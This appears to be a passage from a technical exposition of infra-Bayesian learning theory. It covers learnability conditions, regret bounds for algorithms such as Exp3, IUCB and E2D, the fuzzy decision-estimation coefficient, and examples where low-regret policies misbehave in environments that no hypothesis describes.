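If an agent tried two arms 50 times each and then committed to one, Murphy could mislead it by making arm B look safe during the trial. This fails against an agent that keeps comparing the arms, as an example with two candidate laws shows. Under both laws, arm A causes a loss with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. For arm B, the broad law allows any probability from 0.1 to 0.6, and the narrow law allows any from 0.1 to 0.2.

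| Policy | Worst case, broad law | Worst case, narrow law |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lowest average so far, with tests, as γ → 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose that only the broad law is true, and that Murphy imitates the narrow one by keeping B at 0.1 for 1,000 turns while A stays at 0.4. The agent settles on B. Murphy then raises B to 0.6. Leaving aside the tests and random variation, B's average after m bad turns is

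(100 + 0.6m)/(1,000 + m),

which reaches 0.4 when m is 1,500. At that point the agent goes back to A. It has lost 1,000 over 2,500 turns, or 0.4 per turn, which is exactly what it would have lost by playing A throughout. Murphy had to pay for the bad turns in advance. The agent that committed itself was different because 50 good turns bought Murphy an unlimited number of bad ones.

Discounting makes the trick even less attractive to Murphy, since the good turns come first and count for more. At γ = 0.999, the agent's total loss is only about 0.27, even if it loses 0.4 on every turn after it returns to A. Being kind on A as well would not help Murphy, because if A's average were 0.2, the agent would leave B after 250 bad turns instead of 1,500.

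However, the guarantee concerns the average since the agent's life began, which allows some strange behaviour. If B had been good for a million turns and then broke, the agent would stay with B through about a million and a half bad turns before switching to A. Its regret under the broad law would still be low, because the earlier good turns offset the later bad ones.

### Processes with states

When the environment has states, an action can change what the agent is able to do later. Matolcsi reports Kosoy's theorem that a class of infra-POMDPs is learnable if every member has finitely many states and is communicating. An ordinary POMDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second with probability one. In an infra-POMDP, the policy must do this whatever transition probabilities Murphy chooses from those the law allows.

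The law for the Sumatran tigers is not communicating, because an extinct population never returns. Suppose the conservation group could also reintroduce tigers, with a chance of success between 0.05 and 0.3 each year. Murphy could delay their return, but the probability of failing for 100 years in a row would be at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and it would keep falling toward zero. The group could also get from "extant" to "extinct" with probability one by doing nothing for long enough, so the law would be communicating. If the interval for reintroduction ran from 0 to 0.3, Murphy could keep the chance at 0 forever, and the law would not be communicating even if reintroduction worked well in reality.

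The condition is useful because an agent that can reach any state can recover from its experiments. If recovery takes a limited time on average, the reward lost to it becomes negligible as γ approaches one. Hidden states make the proof harder, since the agent may not know which state it is in after an experiment. Even-Dar and colleagues published a proof for ordinary POMDPs in 2005. Only the statement of the infra-Bayesian theorem appears to be public, not its proof.

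Kosoy has also stated the result for infra-RDPs ("RDP" stands for "regular decision process"). *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* explains that these are processes with hidden states in which the agent can always work out the current state from its past actions and observations. Kosoy adds that conditions weaker than communication are sufficient for infra-RDPs. One is that the process is resettable, meaning the agent can always force a return to the initial state. She mentions even weaker conditions but does not specify them.

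The weaker condition matters because the definition of "communicating", read literally, excludes some very simple laws. For example, if the law is that every second bit is 0, Murphy can make every free bit 0 too, so the agent cannot ensure that it ever reaches the state for a free turn showing 1. The process is still resettable if it starts in the regular state, because it returns there every two turns whatever Murphy does. Matolcsi counts laws of this kind as communicating, presumably because he treats states with the same possible futures as one state.

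### Episodes

The simplest kind of reset is automatic. An episodic infra-MDP returns to its initial state after a fixed number of turns, so nothing carries over from one episode to the next. If the choice between left and right came up again every 100 turns, the wrong choice would no longer be a trap. An agent that chose wrongly once and then corrected itself would have a regret of about 0.01 at γ = 0.9999.

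Kosoy gives a short argument that any finite class of episodic laws is learnable. The agent treats each law as an arm of a bandit, and pulling an arm means following that law's optimal policy for one episode. The agent chooses arms with Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits whose losses an adversary controls. Exp3 gives each arm a weight and picks arms at random, favouring those with higher weights. After each episode, it reduces the chosen arm's weight according to the loss divided by the probability of choosing that arm. For example, a loss of 0.5 on an arm chosen with probability 0.1 counts as a loss of 5. This division makes the estimated loss right on average, because the agent sees that arm's losses only a tenth of the time. Over many episodes, Exp3's average loss approaches or falls below that of the best single arm, however the adversary sets the losses.

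If the true environment obeys a law Λ, then following Λ's optimal policy in every episode would give an average loss of at most V(Λ). Exp3 does nearly as well as the best arm, so it does nearly as well as this policy. This holds for every law in the class, so the regret vanishes under each. Exp3's guarantee is stronger than necessary, and playing the arm with the lowest average loss would also work, because under Λ the policies behave like the arms of an infra-bandit, and at least one of them has a worst case no higher than V(Λ).

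This method establishes learnability but does not use what the laws have in common. If the laws combine 20 yes-or-no features in every possible way, the agent has more than a million arms to test, although testing the features separately might take far less time. More efficient algorithms exist for infra-MDPs. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* treats an infra-MDP as a game against Murphy in which the agent sees each new state but not the distribution Murphy picked. Tian and colleagues had already found a computationally efficient learning algorithm for such games when they are episodic, and its guarantee also applies to episodic infra-MDPs.

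### Laws that depend on the agent's lifespan

Laws have to stay fixed as γ approaches one, because otherwise a law could include a reward that takes a fixed share of the agent's effective lifespan to test. Matolcsi's example is a hot stove that turns things to gold once it has burned the agent for half its effective lifespan. Suppose the loss is 1 for a turn spent touching the stove, 0.5 for an ordinary turn, and 0 for every turn after the gold appears. A second law is the same except that the stove never stops burning the agent.

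If the gold is real, an agent that starts touching the stove at once has a total loss of about 0.39, while one that never touches it has a loss of 0.5. If the gold is not real, an agent that touches the stove for half a lifespan has a loss of about 0.70, compared with 0.5 for one that never does. The agent could compromise by starting later, when the burns count for less, but then the gold would also come later. Even the best compromise has a regret of about 0.07 under one of the two laws. This regret does not shrink as γ approaches one, so the agent fails to learn even though no single burn does lasting damage.

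If the gold always comes after 10,000 burns, the problem disappears in the limit, but an agent with a lifespan of 20,000 turns still faces the same choice as before. Requiring the laws to stay fixed makes the limit meaningful, but it does not help an agent with a particular discount rate.

A learnable class can even contain infinitely many gold laws, in which the gold comes after 10 burns, 100 burns, 1,000 burns and so on. The agent can test any finite number of these in a fixed time, so the theorem on countable classes applies. But at every γ, the class includes a law that would take a substantial part of the agent's life to test.

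The requirement also rules out some laws that a designer might want, such as one that limits the agent's average loss over its whole discounted lifetime. A law can instead limit the average over every 100 turns, but that limit may fail even when the lifetime limit holds.

### What learnability requires

Most known conditions for learnability are sufficient but not necessary. One exception is that a countable class is learnable if and only if all its finite subsets are. The "if" direction follows from the theorem on countable classes, and the "only if" direction holds because policies that learn a class also learn any subset of it. This reduces the problem for countable classes to finite ones, but there seems to be no general test for those.

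A class of laws can be learnable even if none of them is communicating. In the original law for the tigers, extinction is permanent, but its probability is at least 0.06 every year whatever the group does. Almost all of a very long life therefore comes after the extinction under any policy. The group's earlier choices have very little effect on the total loss, so a class of such laws is learnable. Learnability depends on whether a mistake makes a permanent difference compared with what the agent could otherwise have guaranteed.

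For problems divided into separate rounds, classical theory has a lower bound that gives a necessary condition for learning. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that, for any class of models, the decision-estimation coefficient limits how low any algorithm's regret can be. Roughly, the coefficient measures how much an agent can lose under one model when its choices give it little chance of distinguishing that model from another.

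For example, suppose there are a million levers and at most one is good. However the agent divides its choices, some lever gets at most a millionth of them. If that lever is the good one, the agent misses nearly all the available reward and has almost no chance of noticing. Any algorithm therefore needs a number of rounds comparable to the number of levers. With infinitely many levers, no algorithm can guarantee low regret in any fixed number of rounds, even though there are no traps.

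Appel and Kosoy extended this theory to infra-bandits. Their "fuzzy" version of the coefficient uses probability-weighted collections of models that are, on average, hard to distinguish from a reference model. For example, a model whose squared distance from the reference is twice the limit can be included with a weight of one half, and then half its regret counts. In the announcement *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, Kosoy claims that the classical theory comes close to tight bounds for all "reasonable" classes, but says the infra-Bayesian bounds are not quite as tight. Both theories assume that each round starts afresh, so neither determines which classes are learnable when actions have permanent consequences.

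Learnability also depends on how the agent evaluates a law. Kosoy has asked which continuous decision rules, other than the worst-case rule, make natural classes such as the communicating infra-RDPs learnable. According to her, a weighted average of the worst and best cases does. Any rule under which allowing more possibilities never makes a law look worse apparently does too, but she considers such rules uninteresting because the agent can assume that nature acts in its favor. Adding the worst cases for two different reward functions does not, in general, make these classes learnable.

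Kosoy does not know whether any other learnable rules exist. If none do, she thinks this would be a new kind of justification for planning for the worst, since she knows of no axiomatic decision theory that uses learnability as a criterion. The justification would still be incomplete without a reason to prefer the pure worst case to a blend of the worst and the best.

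## How fast learning can go

Learnability guarantees that regret eventually vanishes, but it doesn't specify how long this takes. For example, the general construction for countable classes can take ten billion turns to bring regret down to 0.1. A learning rate bounds the regret after any given number of turns, so it shows whether the guarantee is useful to an agent with a realistic lifespan.

The published rates for infra-Bayesian agents count undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of turns N. For an infra-bandit, let c be the highest expected reward per turn that any arm guarantees. The agent's total regret is

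G(N) = N·c − (lowest expected total reward over N turns),

where the lowest is over all environments that obey the law. Total regret can keep growing while the average regret per turn, G(N)/N, goes to zero. The table shows how many turns three different rates need to reach a given average.

| Total regret | Turns until the average is 0.01 | Turns until the average is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ln N | 9,100 | 117,000 |
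| 10 √N | 1 million | 100 million |
| 10 N^(2/3) | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

Exp3 and similar algorithms achieve a total regret of order √(kN) over N rounds on an infra-bandit with k arms, because they can handle an unconstrained adversary. But this bound gives no guarantee when there are infinitely many arms. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) allows any number of arms and limits the number of unknown parameters instead.

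### Laws made of linear equations

In one of the thesis's examples, a city sets the timings of its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another leads from the neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of trips on the third road is constant but unknown, and so is the expected number of trips to the beach and the cinema combined. The city can't predict how the residents divide their trips between the two, which depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the traffic lights.

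An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes that each arm, here a setting of the traffic lights, has a fixed average reward, which is false in this case. Adversarial algorithms for infinitely many arms assume that the reward on any one day varies with the arm in some regular way. This may also be false, because drivers might suddenly change their habits when a red light exceeds a certain length.

The city's hypothesis is a vector θ that contains the two unknown averages. If the agent plays arm x, the law allows every distribution whose average outcome y satisfies

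F(x, θ, y) = 0,

where F is linear in θ and in y, and can depend on the arm in any continuous way. In the example there are two equations, one for the third road and one for the combined trips. Murphy is free to choose everything that the equations leave open.

This format excludes inequalities. For example, if an agent observes only whether it has suffered a loss, it can't use the hypothesis that arm A causes a loss with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, because an equation can only fix that probability exactly or leave it open. Matolcsi's arm, which makes two of three observations equally likely, does fit the format. The reward function must also be convex and not too steep in the outcome. With finitely many possible observations, suitably scaled expected rewards always meet this condition.

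### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB ("imprecise upper confidence bound"), adapts a standard bandit method that always plays the arm with the highest plausible reward estimate. IUCB uses the most optimistic plausible hypothesis, but takes the worst case over everything that hypothesis leaves open.

1. The agent starts with a set of plausible hypotheses that contains the whole class.
2. It finds the plausible hypothesis with the highest guaranteed reward, and the arm that achieves this guarantee.
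3. It plays that arm repeatedly and keeps track of the average outcome ȳ, until ȳ is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the set.
4. It discards the hypotheses that fit ȳ badly and returns to step 2.

To measure the fit, the agent considers all parameter vectors z for which F(x, z, ȳ) = 0, meaning that the observed average satisfies their equations exactly. Let d(θ) be the distance from θ to the nearest such vector. After τ plays, the agent moves on to step 4 if some plausible θ has

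√τ · d(θ) ≥ 2(D_Z + 1)η,

where D_Z is the number of dimensions of the parameter space and η is a safety margin. It then keeps only the hypotheses with d(θ) ≤ η/√τ. The worst-fitting hypothesis is therefore at least 2(D_Z + 1) times too far away to survive, so every round of elimination shrinks the set considerably. The true hypothesis almost always survives, because the random error in an average of τ outcomes is only of order 1/√τ.

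Another example in the thesis has arms that form a circle, like the settings of a dial. On each turn, the agent sets the dial and observes 0, 1 or 2. The reward is 1 if it observes 2 and 0 otherwise. At every setting, the three probabilities obey one equation, which the uniform distribution always satisfies. At the best setting, the equation fixes the probability of a 2 at 1/3, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/3. At another setting, it fixes the probability of a 1 at 1/3 instead, and Murphy could reduce the probability of a 2 to zero. The agent knows how the equation changes as the dial turns, but not which setting is best.

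All the hypotheses guarantee 1/3, so IUCB picks any of them and plays the setting that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Suppose this setting fixes the probability of a 1. If Murphy uses the uniform distribution, the agent learns nothing but also loses nothing, because a 2 still comes up a third of the time. If Murphy lowers the probability of a 2 to 0.2, the probability of a 0 has to rise to 0.47. After about 110 turns, the shortfall of 2s is three standard errors. Only hypotheses close to the true one can explain an average that is off in this direction, so the agent can discard nearly all the others.

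The √N rate follows from the same calculation. Detecting a shortfall of δ per turn at three standard errors takes about 2/δ² turns, over which the agent loses about 2/δ in total. Murphy therefore does more damage with a smaller shortfall, as long as enough turns remain. The most harmful shortfall is just small enough to escape detection for all N turns, which makes it about √(2/N) per turn, or √(2N) in total. Over 20,000 turns, that is 0.01 per turn and 200 in total.

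### What the bound depends on

Kosoy proves that IUCB's expected total regret is at most of order

(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C,

apart from logarithmic factors. The table gives the five parameters and their values for the dial.

| Parameter | Meaning | Dial |
|---|---|---|
| D_Z | Dimensions of the parameter space | 2 |
| D_W | Independent equations for each arm | 1 |
| C | Highest possible reward minus the lowest | 1 |
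| S | How steeply the allowed averages meet the edge of the possible ones | 0.5 |
| R | How unevenly the equations respond to the parameters | 1.15 |

The averages that satisfy a hypothesis's equations form a flat slice, such as a line or a plane, through the set of all possible averages. S is the sine of an angle that measures how steeply this slice meets the edge of the set. If the angle is steep, an average that nearly satisfies the equations is also close to one that the hypothesis allows. If the angle is shallow, an average can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from every allowed one, so a close fit guarantees little about the reward. S is 1 if the hypothesis fixes a single probability, and at least 1/n if it fixes the probabilities of n events that can occur in any combination. S is 0 if the set of possible averages is a ball and the slice is tangent to it.

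R can be large when most arms reveal almost nothing about the hypothesis. Kosoy constructs a class in which one narrow range of arms guarantees a good reward, and the outcomes of all the other arms barely depend on where that range is. As R grows, the range becomes narrower and harder to find.

The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound because IUCB only plays arms that are optimal under some hypothesis. The constants in the bound are large. For finitely many observations, Kosoy gives a version of the theorem with explicit numbers. For the dial, this version guarantees nothing for roughly the first six billion turns. Until then, the bound on the average regret exceeds 1/3, and even an agent that never saw a 2 would have an average regret of at most 1/3. The actual regret is probably much lower than the bound, because the proof uses loose estimates at many points.

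### Which parameters are necessary

Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved that every algorithm has total regret of at least order D_Z√N on some ordinary bandits with linear rewards. The √N and at least one factor of D_Z are therefore unavoidable.

To show that the regret bound must depend on S, Kosoy uses a class in which the allowed averages are slices that barely enter a cone. If S is of order 1/N, every algorithm has a total regret of at least order N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space of arms. For large D this is nearly proportional to N, so in a bound of the form f(1/S)·√N, f must grow almost as fast as the square root of 1/S. A similar argument shows that the bound must grow at least as fast as R^(1/3). Whether it must also depend on D_W remains open.

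As S goes to zero in this example, the slices become halves of a ball, so the equations turn into inequalities. The lower bound still holds. With D = 21 it is N^0.9, so average regret falls no faster than N^(−0.1), and reducing it tenfold takes at least ten billion times as many turns. This is why the thesis doesn't simply extend its theorem to inequalities. Inequalities don't cause this difficulty when there are only a few arms, because Exp3 can learn those infra-bandits without using the structure of the hypotheses.

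### When regret grows only logarithmically

In the dial example, Murphy could keep the shortfall as small as it liked because the uniform distribution satisfies every hypothesis. In some classes, Murphy can't do this. Suppose θ is true, but IUCB chooses a hypothesis θ′ that guarantees at least as much as θ, and the best arm under θ′ is not optimal under θ. The class has a gap of g if, in every such case, each average that θ allows for that arm is at least g away from every average that θ′ allows. Whatever Murphy does then contradicts θ′, and the agent notices within a limited number of turns.

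One sufficient condition is that, under every hypothesis, the best arm's guaranteed reward exceeds the highest expected reward of any suboptimal arm by at least g. The total regret of IUCB is then at most of order

(R²/S²) · D_W^(5/3) · D_Z⁴ · (ln N)/g,

plus a term that does not grow like √N. From ten thousand turns to a million, ln N grows by half while √N grows tenfold. But the other factors can be enormous. For a repeated game in which the players have k₁ and k₂ possible moves, Kosoy's bound is proportional to (k₁k₂)^(17/3), or about 255,000 if both have three moves. With a gap of 0.1, and leaving aside constants and other logarithms, the bound only improves on the √(k₁N) of adversarial bandit algorithms after about 10¹⁵ turns.

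All of these bounds concern expected regret, so they don't rule out an unlucky run with much higher regret. The agent also has to know N in advance to choose η. Step 2 requires searching through all the plausible hypotheses and their arms, which may be infeasible. The thesis does not analyse how much computation this search takes.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear equations and ask what determines how fast an agent can learn for an arbitrary class of infra-bandits. They call the hypotheses models. An arm can be anything, even a complete policy for an episode. The observation is then everything that happens during the episode.

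The analysis of how fast an agent can learn uses a fuzzy version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which is easiest to define from the classical one. In the classical version, the agent has a forecast M̄, which gives a distribution of observations for each arm, and draws its next arm from a distribution p. A good p should either earn nearly as much reward as possible or produce observations that show when the forecast is wrong.

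In the classical theory, a model M also gives one distribution for each arm. Write f^M(a) for the expected reward of arm a under M, and max f^M for that of the best arm. The coefficient is then

min over p, max over M of [ max f^M − E_p f^M(a) ], subject to E_p D²(M̄(a), M(a)) ≤ ε².

The condition restricts the maximum to models that are hard to tell apart from the forecast when the agent chooses arms from p. D is the Hellinger distance, given by

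D²(μ, ν) = ½ Σ (√μ(o) − √ν(o))², summed over all observations o.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no observation in common.

When M(a) is a credal set, Appel and Kosoy measure the distance from the forecast to the nearest distribution in the set. If the forecast is that an arm pays with probability 0.8, and the model says only that the probability is at least 0.7, the distance is zero. They also replace E_p f^M(a) with the reward under the forecast, since the true environment may pay more than the model's worst case. Their fuzzy coefficient is

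dec(ε, M̄) = min over p, max over w of E[ max f^M − f^M̄(a) ], subject to E[ D²(M̄(a) → M(a)) ] ≤ ε².

Here w assigns the models non-negative weights that sum to at most one, and both expectations are weighted by w and p. The arrow means that the distance is one-sided. The coefficient dec(ε) of the whole class is the highest value over all forecasts.

For example, suppose there are k arms, and the forecast is that each pays 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. Under each model, one particular arm pays 1 with probability at least ½ + Δ, and the other arms can have any probability. For small Δ, the squared distance is about Δ²/2 on that arm and zero on the others. An agent that divides its choices equally plays that arm 1/k of the time, so the model meets the condition if Δ²/(2k) ≤ ε². The largest Δ is therefore ε√(2k), which is also the coefficient for this forecast. With ten arms, this is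 about 4.5ε.

### From forecasts to a regret bound

The algorithm that uses the coefficient is called E2D, for "estimations to decisions". On each turn, it makes a forecast, finds the distribution p that minimises the coefficient for that forecast, and draws an arm from p. It then discards every model whose accumulated squared distance from the forecasts has exceeded a limit β. Appel and Kosoy prove that its total regret on every model in the class satisfies

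G(N) ≤ 2N · dec(ε) + α + 2Nδ, where ε = √(β/N).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distances between the forecasts and any given true model add up to no more than β. Similarly, α limits the total amount by which the forecasts overstate the reward. An infra-Bayesian learner needs this separate limit because its forecasts can be close to a true model and still overstate the reward by a lot. For example, if an arm's reward is at least 0.7 under a true model, the actual reward is 0.8, and the forecast is always 0.9, then the forecast fits the model perfectly but is too high on every turn. An ordinary learner wouldn't need α, because forecasts close to the true distribution can't overstate the reward by much.

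Appel and Kosoy produce the forecasts with a betting market like the one in Kosoy's 2017 paper, but add a pessimistic bettor that profits if the forecasts overstate the reward. For a class of n models, β is ln(2n/δ) and α is of order √N.

With 1,000 models, a δ of 0.001 and a million turns, β is 14.5 and ε is 0.0038. If the coefficient of the class is 4.5ε, the average regret is at most about 0.042, of which 0.034 comes from the coefficient. Increasing the class to a million models would only raise β to 21.4, because β grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

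The lower bound is weaker and applies only if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than some power of ε with exponent less than 1. The table compares the two bounds, leaving out logarithms and the difficulty of forecasting.

| Coefficient | Upper bound on total regret | Lower bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | N^(1/2) | none |
| ε^(1/2) | N^(3/4) | N^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | N^(5/6) | N^(3/4) |

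The upper and lower bounds in the second row imply that reducing the average regret tenfold takes between 100 and 10,000 times as many turns.

The two bounds are still enough to decide whether a class has a power-law rate, meaning that some algorithm keeps total regret below order N^q on every model at once, for some q below one. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no such rate exists. If it shrinks at least as fast as some positive power, E2D achieves one, provided that β and α also grow more slowly than N by some power. Every finite class meets this condition. A power-law rate is a stricter requirement than learnability. For example, an algorithm with total regret N/ln N has vanishing average regret, but the average is still 0.07 after a million turns, and squaring the number of turns only halves it.

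### Faster rates for bandits and episodes

For Kosoy's linear setting with finitely many observations, Appel and Kosoy show that the coefficient is at most of order (R/S)·√(D_W·D_Z)·ε, and that β is of order D_Z, both apart from logarithms. Since ε is √(β/N), the total regret is of order

(R/S) · D_Z · √(D_W · N).

This bound is linear in D_Z, which is the best possible dependence, while IUCB's is quadratic. When D_Z is 10, the bound is ten times lower than IUCB's, and the number of turns needed to guarantee a given average regret is a hundred times lower.

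For episodic infra-MDPs with H turns per episode, n states and k actions, total regret over N episodes is at most of order H√(n³kN). This bound holds when the law allows at least one environment in which the expected reward over the rest of the episode never exceeds 1.

The class of all infra-MDPs is too large for their forecasting method, because a credal set of next states can have any convex shape. Their solution is to replace each infra-MDP with a much simpler law. For every state and turn of the episode, the simpler law recommends one action and states one inequality about its result:

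E[ r + f(s′) ] ≥ v,

where r is the reward on this turn, s′ is the next state, and f and v take values between 0 and 1. The law says nothing about the other actions. If f(s′) is the reward that the original law guarantees from s′ onwards, and v is the reward it guarantees from the present state, then following the recommended actions earns at least the original guarantee. The simpler law is true whenever the original is, so an agent with low regret on the simpler laws has low regret on all infra-MDPs. It never needs to learn the shapes of the credal sets.

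The algorithm is not computationally efficient. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a √N rate for these processes was an open question when Appel and Kosoy published their paper.

### Games with a hidden opponent

The earlier rate for this problem came from a game theory paper, *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020), about an agent that plays an episodic game with states against an opponent whose moves it can't see. Kosoy has pointed out that the paper's efficient algorithm also learns episodic infra-MDPs.

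The agent can't learn the rules of such a game even from unlimited data, because the next state also depends on the hidden move. Tian and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps an optimistic estimate of each state's value, which it updates with the rewards and next states it observes. At each state, it chooses actions with a rule similar to Exp3. Its total regret is of order N^(2/3), however many moves the opponent has.

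They measured regret against the value of the game, which is the reward that the best policy guarantees against any opponent. To justify this choice, they proved the exponential lower bound on regret against the best policy in hindsight that Appel and Kosoy cite. In their construction, the agent must enter a fixed combination of H bits, one per turn, and gets a high reward only if every bit is right. The states it passes through are random and reveal nothing about the combination. With H = 20 there are about a million combinations, and the agent can only try them one by one. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) describes a drawback of the weaker benchmark, which requires the agent to be safe against every opponent but not to exploit a weak one.

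In the same parameters, the 2020 bound is H²(nkN²)^(1/3). Appel and Kosoy attribute one factor of H to a different limit on the rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their own bound is lower only when N exceeds n⁷k, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions. With fewer episodes, the 2020 algorithm has the better guarantee, and it is also feasible to run.

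The newer bound also doesn't apply to all the games that Tian and colleagues considered. Liu, Luo and colleagues point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) that Appel and Kosoy let the opponent see the agent's current action before responding, whereas in the original games both players move at once. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing which side of a coin the opponent will show. If both move at once, the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 0.5 by guessing at random. If the opponent sees the guess first, the agent can't guarantee any reward, so every policy has zero regret. As of February 2026, the best known rate for regret against the value of the game with simultaneous moves was still N^(2/3), and the best lower bound was √N.

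Liu and colleagues also show that an agent can learn faster against an opponent that rarely changes. Their algorithm has total regret of order √N against a fixed opponent, even compared with the best policy in hindsight. If the opponent's behaviour varies more, the bound rises gradually to N^(2/3). The agent doesn't need to know how much the opponent will vary. A similar result for infra-MDPs would be useful, since most real environments are not adversarial.

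### From a fixed number of turns to discounting

Infra-Bayesian learnability concerns discounted loss, so these rates need converting. For memoryless laws the conversion is simple. Fix an environment that obeys the law, and let dᵢ be the agent's expected shortfall on turn i, which is c minus its expected reward. Write G_t for the sum of the first t shortfalls. Then

(1 − γ)(d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …) = (1 − γ)²(G₁ + γG₂ + γ²G₃ + …).

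The two sides are equal because dᵢ is part of every G_t with t > i, and the weights of those terms add up to γⁱ/(1 − γ). Now suppose that G_t is at most C√t at every time t, where C is a constant. For γ close to one, the sum of γ^(t−1)√t over all t is approximately the integral of √t · e^(−(1−γ)t), which equals (√π/2)(1 − γ)^(−3/2). The normalised discounted regret is therefore at most about

0.89 · C · √(1 − γ).

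This holds for every environment that obeys the law, including the worst one. If C is 10, the regret is at most 0.089 for an effective lifespan of 10,000 turns and 0.0089 for a million turns. With a total regret of 10t^(2/3), the limits would be 0.42 and 0.09.

The calculation requires a bound at every time t, but IUCB and E2D only have one for a horizon N that the agent chooses in advance. The standard remedy, which Appel and Kosoy mention for E2D, is to restart the algorithm with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If each run has a regret of at most C√N for its own horizon N, the total regret after t turns is at most about 3.4·C√t. This bound holds even partway through a run. If the run's regret so far were above C√N, Murphy could use the worst distribution for each arm from then on. No arm's worst case is better than c, so the regret could not decrease, and the run would end with a regret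 above C√N.

With doubling horizons, the discounted regret is at most about 3·C·√(1 − γ). An agent that knows γ can lower this bound to about 1.6·C·√(1 − γ) by using a fixed horizon and restarting every 1.26 effective lifespans.

For laws with states, the conversion can fail at the restarts, because an agent with a fixed horizon has no reason to care what happens afterwards. For example, a farmer who only wants to eat as well as possible for ten years will eat the seed corn in the tenth, leaving nothing to sow for the next ten-year plan. Under a memoryless law, the guarantee c is the same every turn whatever the agent did before, but with states, earlier actions affect what the agent can still guarantee, so the regrets of separate runs don't simply add up.

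Episodic laws avoid this problem because every episode starts from the same state, so the agent can treat each one as a single turn. Discounting within an episode adds an error of order H(1 − γ), which vanishes faster than √(1 − γ). For laws with states that never reset, a rate would also have to account for how long the agent takes to recover from its mistakes. The 2024 thesis leaves persistent states to future work, and the 2025 paper covers them only within episodes.

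## Behaviour in environments that no hypothesis fully describes

Infra-Bayesian regret bounds cover every environment that obeys a law in the agent's class, including environments far too complex for the agent to describe. How much protection this gives depends on what the laws guarantee. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* tests this protection in three environments. In each, the agent plays X or Y on every turn and then observes a 0 or a 1. Y always incurs 1 more loss than X, and the observations don't depend on the agent's actions, so it is obvious to an onlooker that the agent should always play X.

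### An alternating sequence

Suppose first that X has a loss of 0 and Y has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes, and that the agent's hypotheses are ordinary bandits. One policy plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, …, and plays X forever after the first break. Any bandit is likely to break this pattern soon. If Y produces a 1 half the time, the policy plays Y for two turns on average, and no other probability of a 1 raises that average above 2.2. The regret is therefore at most about 2.2(1 − γ), or 0.0022 at γ = 0.999. This bound approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, so the policy learns the class.

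If the real environment alternates, the same policy plays Y forever and has a total loss of 1, the highest possible. A little noise in the environment doesn't prevent this failure. Another of Matolcsi's policies plays Y as long as the first n observations contain at most √n immediate repetitions and the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n. The pattern can therefore break a hundred times in ten thousand turns while the agent keeps playing Y, and the policy still has low regret on every bandit.

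Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived, since it is hard to see why training would produce such a policy. It shows only that such a policy can have low regret. But the danger extends beyond the chance that the world could happen to match some arbitrary string, because a pattern can be simple and natural in the real environment and still be extremely unlikely under all the agent's hypotheses.

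With these losses, replacing the bandits with infra-bandits solves the problem. One infra-bandit allows any observations. Under that law, always playing X guarantees a loss of 0, while Murphy can make the foolish policy lose 1 on every turn by alternating the observations. The foolish policy's regret is 1, so an agent that learns the class can't follow that policy.

The harder version adds a loss of 10 whenever the agent observes a 1. (Dividing all losses by 11 would bring them back into the range from 0 to 1 without changing any comparison.) Under the law that allows everything, Murphy can show a 1 on every turn, so that the agent loses at least 10 per turn. An alternating sequence would mislead the agent, but it would lose only 6 per turn, an average of 5 from the observations and 1 from playing Y. Murphy therefore prefers to show 1s, and the foolish policy has no regret under this law.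 If a law limits the probability of a 1 to 0.99, the alternating pattern lasts at most 200 turns on average, and the regret from it vanishes as γ approaches one. In the real alternating environment, however, the policy loses 6 per turn when it could lose 5.

This argument assumes that each law treats the two actions alike. Suppose a law allows anything after Y but limits the probability of a 1 after X to 0.1. Always playing X then guarantees a loss of at most 1, while the foolish policy can lose 6. The conclusion still holds if the policy is changed to try X on rare test turns when a 1 is due, and to switch to a policy that learns infra-bandits after any break in the pattern. If the law limits the 1s after either action, the pattern soon breaks. If it doesn't, the best guarantee is a loss of at most 10, which a loss of 6 satisfies. The changed policy has vanishing regret on every infra-bandit,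 yet it still plays Y almost all the time if the world alternates.

Infra-bandits fail here because none of them describes the alternation. A true infra-bandit would have to allow a guaranteed 0 on some turns and a guaranteed 1 on others. A convex set that contains both also contains every probability in between, so the only true law in the class is the one that allows everything.

### The square-free numbers

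A broader class removes this particular failure. A law with two states can require the observations to alternate. This guarantees 5 per turn, so the foolish policy then has a regret of 1. But another foolish policy can wait for a more complicated pattern.

A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it. The first few are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10. Suppose the agent observes a 1 on every square-free turn and a 0 on the rest. The proportion of 1s approaches 6/π² (about 0.608). The sequence never settles into a cycle, so any ordinary process with finitely many states assigns negligible probability to a long stretch of it. A classical agent whose hypotheses are communicating POMDPs with finitely many states can therefore play Y for as long as the observations follow this sequence and still have low regret on its whole class. In the square-free environment it loses about 7.08 per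 turn instead of 6.08.

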